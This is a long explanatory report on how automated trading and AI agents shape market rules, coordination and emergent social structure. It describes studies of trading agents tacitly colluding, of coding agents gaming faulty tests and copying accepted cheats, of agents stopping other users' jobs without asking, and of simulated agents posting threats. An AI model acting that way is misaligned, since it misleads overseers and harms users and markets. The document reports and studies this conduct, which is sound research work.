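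The United States had about eight stock exchanges in 2005. According to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), it now has 17, and regulators have approved three more. Aquilina and colleagues also count more than 50 other venues where the same shares are traded.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, attributes much of this growth to its own Rule 611. The 2005 rule generally forbids trading a share at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Any new exchange that shows a good price can therefore count on orders, and brokers have to connect to it, directly or through someone else, even if very little trading happens there. The rule was meant to protect investors, but it also guaranteed new exchanges income from connection fees.

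Order types have multiplied too. An order type is a set of instructions attached to an order, such as "buy only at this price or better" or "cancel whatever you cannot fill at once". Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports the SEC's view that exchanges and brokers built many order types and routing programs around Rule 611. A companion rule discourages locked markets, in which a buyer on one exchange and a seller on another quote the same price. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the SEC believes exchanges created some order types purely to avoid breaking this companion rule.

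The SEC may overstate the effect of its own Rule 611. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has opposed the rule since its introduction and now wants to repeal it. Trading also spread across many venues in Europe after 2007, when the European Union opened national exchanges to competition without adopting a similar rule. Automation made the spread practical in both places, because a program can watch 17 exchanges at once, which a human broker cannot do. Regulation probably encouraged more exchanges and the order types that exist only to satisfy a rule, while automation made both easy to handle.

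Blockchains offer a cleaner test, because automated trading developed on them with far less regulation. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, the largest one for automated trading, adds a block of new transactions about every 12 seconds. Whoever decides the order of transactions within a block can profit from that choice. For example, if a large purchase is about to raise the price of a token, a program can buy the token just before the purchase and sell it just after.

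Specialists soon divided this work among themselves. Programs called searchers look for profitable sequences of transactions. Builders combine these sequences with ordinary transactions into complete blocks and bid to have their blocks chosen. Relays pass the bids to validators, the computers that add blocks to the chain, and hide each block's contents until the validator has committed to it. Without the relay, a validator could copy a searcher's sequence and keep the profit.

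No financial regulator asked for these roles. People designed the main ones in response to programs competing over the order of transactions, partly to stop searchers from flooding the network with competing bids. This is good evidence that machine trading can create a finer division of labour by itself. It can also concentrate the work, as on Ethereum, where a handful of builders have produced most blocks.

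### Standard contracts, clearing and batch auctions

Relations between individual traders have meanwhile become much simpler. Each E-mini contract, for example, is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, expires in one of four months of the year and settles in cash, so the buyer and seller negotiate only the price and the number of contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) notes that the exchange does not reveal who is behind an order, so traders cannot favour friends, punish enemies or build alliances. In the terms of the animal studies, the market has almost no relational complexity.

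Central clearing lets traders deal safely with strangers. Once two parties agree on a trade, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. If one of them goes bankrupt, the clearing house still pays the other. Each trader therefore has to judge one institution instead of every possible partner, much like the hub that replaces thousands of pairwise ties.

Clearing also cancels debts that offset each other. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million and C owes A $90 million. The three banks owe $290 million in total, but with a clearing house, A pays in $10 million, C receives $10 million and B owes nothing.

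Like any hub, the clearing house needs its own rules. It has to collect deposits from its members, raise them when prices become volatile and decide who bears the loss if a member's deposit is too small. Futures exchanges used clearing houses long before computers, and governments required them for many more contracts after the 2008 financial crisis, so machines did not cause this simplification.

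Batch auctions could simplify the order book too. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example of the $100.00 fund, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer. If it failed, the ten fast traders would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards $100.05 and eliminating the profit from being first. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching would give computers time to process each set of orders and might make small crashes less likely.

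The agents in Chupilkin's experiment did well under a similar rule, a call market, which is a batch auction that runs once per round. But most large exchanges still process orders continuously. A better rule does not automatically replace an existing one, particularly when some firms have invested heavily in the old one. Batching can also leave middlemen in place. CoW Protocol, a trading service on Ethereum, gives everyone in a batch the same price for the same token, but relies on specialist programs called solvers that compete to find the best way to match the orders.

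### Traders that learn to hold back

Machines may also simplify a market by learning not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several traders know an asset's true value. The traders used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions, records how much each one earns and gradually settles on the best. They could not communicate, and each remembered only the previous round's price and asset value, but they still learned to make higher profits than they would have made by competing.

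They did this by trading less. For example, two traders might know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy might raise the price by $1. If each tries to earn as much as it can, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises by $6.67 and each earns about $1,111. If each buys only 250 shares, the price rises by $5 and each earns $1,250. But a trader whose rival buys 250 could earn about $1,406 by buying 375, so both will keep to 250 only if something stops them from buying more.

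In Dou and colleagues' simulations, two mechanisms kept the trading programs' orders small. When there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect an asset's value, the programs learned to punish large orders. If the price moved much further than small orders could explain, they all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced their profits. This resembles a strategy that economists had already described for human cartels.

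When random trading was heavy, the price no longer revealed which programs had traded too aggressively, so punishment could not work. The programs still held back, because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders have more variable results than small ones. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck often stopped placing large orders, so it never gathered the evidence that the loss was due to chance. If it had good luck, it kept placing them until a bad result made it stop. The programs therefore tended to settle on small orders. Because they all shared the flaw, they all became cautious, and their profits rose. Dou and colleagues call restraint enforced by punishment "artificial intelligence" and restraint caused by the learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

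Either way, the traders coordinated without a contract, a meeting or an organisation. By most measures, this coordination makes a market simpler, but also worse for everyone else, because prices contain less information about what assets are worth and other investors find it harder to trade on good terms.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial commentator Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say does not exist. The objection matters legally, since competition law often depends on proof of an agreement, but it does not change the effect on prices.

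It is less certain that real markets behave like the simulation. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and every trader in it used the same algorithm with the same settings. They expect something similar in practice because trading firms often build on similar AI models. They also argue that no firm would gain by adopting a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. The speed race is a reason to doubt this, because firms kept buying faster equipment even though their rivals did the same.

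Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has warned about collusion between algorithms, and that Gary Gensler, its chairman until January 2025, said machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. The SEC has approved an order type at the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. If regulators decide to look for tacit collusion, they will need new kinds of monitoring, so simpler behaviour among the traders would make the institutions around them more complex.

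### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

One afternoon in 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report, which traces the crash to programs reacting to each other. The times below are in New York time.

**Before 2:30 p.m.** Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Offers to buy E-mini contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

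**2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used people as well as programs, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

At 2:41 p.m., high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, started to sell the roughly 3,300 contracts they had bought, partly to each other. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a target of 9 per cent rises from 900 contracts to 4,500, even if hardly anyone new wants to buy. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

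**2:45:13 p.m.** For 14 seconds the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 but ending up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price dropped by another 1.7 per cent, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover.

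Between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., the trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had shut themselves down because prices were moving too quickly, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened. With few buyers and sellers left, some orders met only "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted to satisfy a rule that they must always offer to buy and sell. More than 20,000 trades were made at least 60 per cent away from 2:40 prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

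No single program had to be complicated for this to happen. The fund's selling rule fits in one sentence. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

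The crash also suggests that having many exchanges was not the whole problem. The first part of the crash happened in E-mini trading, which all takes place on one exchange. The stub quotes came from a human rule that worked badly once machines withdrew from the market together.

Explaining the crash took much longer than the crash itself. The two regulators published their preliminary findings on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and their final report on 30 September, 147 days after it. The final report was still incomplete. In February 2015, almost five years after the crash, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who had worked from London. He had used a program to mislead other traders by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing.

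Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. An order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2016), the futures regulator, found that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. It is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash. When a judge sentenced him in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times reported only that his trades "may have contributed" (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). Although every order could be recorded to the second or better, it took years to find a possible cause, and that delay matters for anyone who hopes to oversee faster agents.

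Regulators responded with more rules. Within five weeks, the SEC approved automatic five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. In September it extended the pauses to about a thousand companies and approved clearer procedures for cancelling mistaken trades. Machines created the need for these rules fairly directly, because human traders on a floor rarely need a compulsory pause.

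### A rule that machines may replace

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed a change in the other direction, repealing Rule 611 and the companion rule on locked markets. The vote was unanimous, but the commission had only three members at the time, all Republicans (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). Atkins said in the SEC's announcement (2026) that the proposal was meant to "simplify market structure" and reduce costs.

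The SEC's argument resembles the theory that capable agents need fewer institutions. In 2005 it wanted a rule to connect the exchanges, because an order sent to one might miss a better price on another. According to Sidley, the SEC now thinks that automated trading and sophisticated routing programs have made the rule unnecessary. A broker's program can compare every exchange and find the best price without a legal duty to do so.

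A program that can find the best price will not necessarily use it for the customer's benefit. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, raised a related concern in August 2026 when it opposed repealing the SEC's best-execution rule for stocks. CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026) reports that the firm expects repeal to lead brokers to send more small investors' orders to private venues, where they could ignore better prices on the public exchanges. Traders would then have less reason to display good prices in public. Citadel also estimates that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, a tiny amount for a market of this size, but the SEC is also concerned about the cost of connecting to so many exchanges.

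Citadel suggests keeping the rule but protecting only the prices of exchanges that handle a minimum share of trading. This would discourage tiny exchanges but add another condition to the rulebook.

In *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, Lyudvig (2026) reported in October that changes to the wider set of rules could come in early 2027. Repeal might simplify less than the SEC hopes. Morrison Foerster points out that each exchange could keep or rewrite its own rules on locked markets, so traders' programs might have to follow 17 private rules instead of a single national rule.

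## Controlled experiments on agreement and competition among AI agents

Chupilkin built a small market that he could rerun with different traders or one rule changed, which nobody can do with a real stock market. Other researchers have tested groups of language models in even simpler settings. When the agents have no reason to disagree, they often settle on a shared choice without help. They coordinate much less well when each works for a different person or when they compete for something scarce.

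### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, k or z, with equal numbers of each at the start. The labels had to be meaningless because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". The researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current labels, and asked it which label to support. In the main runs they repeated this until each agent had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory, could not see their own last choice and got no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

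Most of the models tended to pick whichever label was already more common. The chance that an agent picks the first label is roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the average opinion: the number of agents with the first label minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents have k and 20 have z, m is 10/50, or 0.2. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the majority. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps P(m) between 0 and 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

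An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random. At higher values, the outcome depends first on whether β is greater than 1. In the group of 50, 60 per cent of the agents have chosen k. If β is 0.5, an agent that chooses again picks k only 55 per cent of the time, so the group drifts back towards an even split. If β is 2, the agent picks k 69 per cent of the time, so k's lead grows.

A growing majority may still stop short of full agreement. Even when all the others have chosen k, an agent picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. Full agreement comes easily only if this number is below one, which gives the approximate condition

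β > (ln N)/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A group of 50 needs a β of about 1.96, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.45. Below that level, the group becomes unanimous only through a rare run of luck, and the expected wait grows exponentially with its size.

Larger groups need a higher β to agree, but most models' β falls as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In another simulation, they started with 150 Llama agents and split a group by label whenever it failed to agree. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to agree.

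The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the published version added no newer ones. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model "obeys the same mathematical law". This slightly overstates the result, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and sometimes went against a small majority.

### A loose comparison with human groups

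De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits on group size with Dunbar's number, which came from the social brain hypothesis. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge could agree in larger groups, and people, with a limit of about 200, fell close to the same trend. The University of Konstanz goes further in a press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, and concludes that language models are much better than people at reaching a shared solution.

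The two limits measure different things. Dunbar's number concerns relationships, but these agents had none and treated every name on a list of random names alike. They had only two options and no conflicting interests. The researchers did not give people the same task. A short program with almost no intelligence could reach agreement in a group of any size by always copying the majority. The agents' limit therefore shows how consistently a model follows the majority.

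In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls majority-following a basic ingredient of coordination that "says nothing about division of labor". He also expects that adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That is plausible if the agents share the goals, but experiments with separate users suggest that goals make coordination harder when agents don't share them.

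### Conventions that start between pairs

Agents at work will often deal with one partner at a time and never see what the whole population is doing. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this situation with a naming game. They paired 24 agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a memory of its last five games but was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a population.

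Agents running on three of the four models settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, while those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. The task is Lewis's driving example with more options and more players, and the agents solved it without a leader, a vote or any view of the whole group.

Llama 3.1 agents developed a preference between letters only once they had memories of earlier games. When they had only Q and M to choose from, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is not distinguishable from chance, so testing one agent without a history would have missed the preference. An agent that tried M, failed, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew because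 agents repeated whatever had just worked.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Language models required between 2 per cent, or about one agent in a population of 48, and 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. So the popularity of a convention among agents does not show whether it is very fragile or very hard to remove.

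Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They gave 14 models the rules of the game, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good move. The agents might simply have been reproducing material about such games from their training data.

Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked the models how many players there were, every model assumed it had a single partner. If each agent had stuck with the first letter that worked, as the theory of a two-player game recommends, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Textbook knowledge also cannot explain why M beats Q, or why some Llama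 populations abandoned an established letter without outside pressure.

The reply is convincing about which convention the agents adopt, but less convincing about why they converge at all. The dispute matters less for predicting what agents will do, because agents in real use were trained on the same textbooks. If that knowledge helps them agree in an experiment, it may well help them elsewhere. The criticism is more serious for anyone who wants to use these agents as stand-ins for people.

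### Larger groups and hidden preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, much of the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as the population grows, using four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. An agent that remembers up to five games with two possible words can have only 1,365 different memories, so the team measured how likely each model was to pick each word given each memory. They could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

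Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

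Chance mattered less in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of agreements that fell on "African" rose with the size of the group:

| Number of agents | Agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In small groups, a few chance matches at the start can decide the result. In a large group, these average out, and the model's slight tendencies decide it instead. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A large population of copies could therefore be easier to predict than a small one. But predicting the outcome requires simulating the group, since a single agent's preferences can suggest the wrong outcome.

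Flint and colleagues' GPT-4o agents agreed in groups of 1,000, although De Marzo and colleagues had put the model's limit at about 80. Flint's agents, unlike De Marzo's, had memories and were rewarded for matching, and they met one partner at a time instead of reading a list of everyone's choices. The limit of 80 therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a designer might raise it just by changing what each agent sees.

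Large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "less" or "more", because whenever one word came close to winning, the agents' responses pushed the group back towards a mixture.

### Agreeing on what nobody prefers

Meaningless labels and single words leave out cases in which a model has a clear view of its own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, returned to the test with the full list and replaced the labels with 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. They used nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5, so majority-following is not confined to the models of 2024. The curve needed one more number, h, for the model's own preference:

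P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4 per cent of the time when everyone else supports the second. A group that starts out united behind the second opinion will settle at about 94 per cent support for it, even though every member leans towards the first. With a β of 2, this can happen whenever h is below about 0.27. If the preference is stronger than that, the group shifts to the first opinion.

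More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell into this range for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini. Temporary pressure could also have a permanent effect. For one pair of opinions about gender, the researchers changed the position of a group of 50 agents by adding 35 with a fixed view, and the group did not change back when the 35 were removed. On energy policy, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect, because the model's preference for renewable energy was too strong.

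De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call such a group "misaligned", by which they mean only that it has settled on a position its members would not have reached if they had started evenly split. The experiment does not show that the position is harmful. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons, so a single well-informed agent had no way to persuade the rest.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that write code to fit particular tests, which is clearly wrong. He gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade fitting code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. His 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents.

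When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Unlike a convention, a cheat passes the test whether or not anyone else uses it. The record apparently showed agents a method that worked and suggested that it was allowed.

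Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw the rejected code cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

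Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

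Whether an agent copies an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Another model from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in a different study that Vaid cites.

### When agents need to differ

Agreement can hurt a group even when every member has good information and means well. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to choose between two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so the group could finish eight if it split up. All nine agents received the same prompt, which said that A was working again. In all 24 runs with Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, every agent chose A, so each run completed six jobs and left B unused.

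All the agents picked A because they reasoned in the same way from the same facts, though each would have done better at B given what the others did. Identical reasoning can help copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it hurt the group. If each agent had picked A with a probability of three in four, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a similar problem over hundreds of rounds. In each round, seven agents decided whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them, much like a charging station shared by electric cars. Each agent ran a small language model that predicted demand from recent rounds. Some agents could also learn how far to follow or oppose their model's prediction.

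Johnson compared them with agents that tossed a weighted coin. With seven cars and two charging points, each car tried to charge with a probability of 2/7, so by the binomial formula more than two cars turned up in about 32 per cent of rounds. When there was room for three or fewer, the coin-tossers caused the least overcrowding. Identical learning agents caused the most, because they changed their behaviour together and arrived at the same time. Learning agents with different models fell in between, but they did much better than the coin-tossers when there was room for at least four.

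Johnson then let the agents form groups with others that behaved similarly. They usually divided into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which limited the size of any herd. When there was room for only two agents, grouping reduced overcrowding by about 12 percentage points. When there was plenty of room, it made overcrowding slightly worse, because agents in groups did not spread out as well. The agents did not invent this extra structure, since Johnson's software supplied the rules for joining and leaving a group.

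The main experiment in Johnson's paper does not fully support the claim in its title. The coin-tossers' probability was based on the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the learning agents knew. The models were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and only predicted digits. However, Johnson cites a separate test of the same game with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the more capable models did worse. The safer conclusion is that agents that learn in the same way tend to crowd together, and that a little randomness can help more than a better forecast.

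### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Johnson's agents could not communicate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested much stronger agents that could send messages, using tasks closer to office life. Several users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users; in another, each had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

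| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

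The causes were often mundane. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message arrived. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, partly because they still shared the patients' notes.

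Small rules fixed much of this. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed orders and bookings succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. At the clinic, three instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 71 to 95 per cent, well above what the coordinator achieved. In the code queue, a shared list of priorities did about as well as appointing a leader. These results don't show whether agents would create and keep such roles themselves.

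These results are evidence against the idea that capable agents can manage without institutions, but they do not show that everyone should share one agent. The coordinator could read every user's request, and nobody had a reason to lie to it. Rival companies would be less willing to reveal what they wanted, so the bargaining problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described would return. The score also measured the whole group's outcome, so an agent could lower it by being loyal to its own user.

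### When agreement is worth having

Agents converge most easily when they can see what others have chosen and matching them is beneficial, or at least harmless. If any option will do, as with a file format, quick agreement saves effort, makes each agent easier to predict, and keeps relational complexity low even in a very large population.

The same habit is dangerous when a question has a right answer. Dolan describes a follow-up study in which models compared the lengths of lines. They made no mistakes alone but gave some wrong answers when told that a group had done so, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges". ScienceAlert gives a less dramatic example, in which programming agents keep copying an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. An observer who saw a thousand agents agree could not tell whether each had checked the answer or most had copied the first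 few.

When users want different things, the experiments give little reason to expect their agents to reach a good arrangement on their own. The remedies that worked were very small institutions, such as a priority list or a requirement to read messages before buying. None of these studies ran long enough to show whether such institutions would stay small, or whether agents would find ways around the rules and make more rules necessary.

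## Simulated societies and AI teams: whether roles and rules form and last

Roles and rules take time to form, so some researchers leave groups of agents running for days or for thousands of turns. In some of these simulations the agents have no task, which gives them little reason to specialise. In others they share a job, such as writing a program, but the people who set up the team usually supply much of its organisation. In both cases it matters which structures the agents produced and which the designers supplied.

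### Agents with nothing to do

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, studied 50 agents that had no goals, jobs or assigned contacts. Each agent had a persona (a written character description) and a memory it wrote itself. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and the software woke any agent that had been idle for 30 minutes. The team ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. All agents in these runs used the same version of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

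Almost all the agents were in contact with others during the first few hours, but most pairs soon lost contact. Two agents counted as in contact during any hour when one wrote to the other, mentioned it or read one of its posts. A pair counted as sustained if it stayed in contact for seven hours in a row. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 agents, an average of about 81 (6.6 per cent) became sustained, or about three regular partners per agent.

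These ties lasted long only by the standards of a short simulation. When a sustained pair was in contact in one hour, it was still in contact the next hour 81 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the method of calculation. At those rates, an unbroken run of contact would continue for another four to nine hours on average. Pairs that had gone quiet had about a 1.4 per cent chance of resuming contact in any given hour.

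The overall pattern was much the same in every run. Of 37 measures, such as how often pairs fell silent, 32 were stable, meaning that their standard deviation across the ten runs was less than 71 per cent of their average. That test was lenient, but half of the 31 measures the team displays varied by 17 per cent or less. The five unstable measures all tracked whether similar agents tended to be in contact. Their averages were close to zero, so even small differences between runs were large by comparison.

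It is harder to show that the same agents pair up each time. Twenty-three pairs became sustained in at least four of the ten runs, when only three or four would be expected to if every pair had the same 6.6 per cent chance in each run. Part of this excess comes from agents that have many partners in every run and are bound to repeat some of them. A stricter comparison kept each agent's number of partners the same and shuffled who was paired with whom. This predicted about 12 repeated pairs, so the real number was still nearly twice what chance would produce.

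This result did not appear in other versions of the world. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, no pair became sustained in four or more runs, although about two would be expected to by chance. Three other sets of personas, with five runs each, also showed no excess, but five runs are too few to detect an effect of this size. The evidence that contact narrows to a few partners is therefore much stronger than the evidence that particular agents tend to end up together.

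Even the narrowing depended on the model. The same personas kept very different numbers of regular partners, out of a possible 49, when they ran on other models:

| Model | Regular partners per agent | Share of regular contact that went to the main partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.2 | 58% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 5% |

The last two rows come from one run each. The Gemini agents' 39 partners may not all be real relationships, because reading a post counted as contact and the team describes these agents' engagement with the world as shallow. Still, an owner could abruptly change how complex a population's relationships are by switching to a new model.

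Similar personalities did not predict which pairs of agents would keep interacting. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were about 1.2 times as likely as average to continue. But how much two agents wrote to each other in those hours was a better predictor, and adding the emotional match barely improved the prediction.

Relationships also followed memories. In one test, the team swapped the memories and message histories of two agents with different regular partners but left their personas in place. In an unchanged copy of the world, one agent received 574 messages from its regular partner. After the swap, the partner sent that agent none and began writing to the one that now held its memories. The test covered only one pair of agents over 24 hours. If the effect is general, a company could transfer a business relationship from one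 agent to another by copying a file.

Alisch and colleagues measured ties, so we can learn little about roles or rules from their results. They suspect that contact narrowed because the agents had no task, and they expect wider networks among agents that compete for resources or must coordinate with many partners.

### Agents that can starve

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave agents a reason to organise. Its 20 agents start with a little energy in a world of 50 by 50 squares. They lose energy at every step, regain it by eating food, and die when it runs out or when they are 100 steps old. They can give each other energy, steal it, or spend it to produce offspring. They can also send messages to nearby agents and leave notes that others can read, edit or destroy.

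The researchers ran each version of this world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. In the main version, the prompt explained how the world worked and gave very little guidance about what to do. Most notes were greetings or lists of places with food. Some assigned each agent a different area of the map to search. A few became shared documents, such as a "collaboration wiki" that listed what each contributor had added.

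In the rarest notes, agents claimed authority. Late in one run, they wrote some notes ordering every agent to report to a particular square and others calling for independence. One note then threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The dispute lasted 187 steps, or nearly two lifetimes. It shows that agents could write rules much more easily than they could get others to follow them. The researchers report that these notes had a disproportionate influence on groups, but they leave open when such institutions persist across generations.

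Some institutions did less than their names suggest. An "energy sharing portal", for example, was a text note that could not itself move any energy. It contained instructions for agents to use the "give" action, which the designers had already provided.

The division of labour also relied on personality differences that the designers had built in. Each agent's prompt contained scores for traits such as openness and conscientiousness. One group of agents wrote a guide that assigned work according to these scores, with open agents exploring unknown areas and conscientious ones planning routes.

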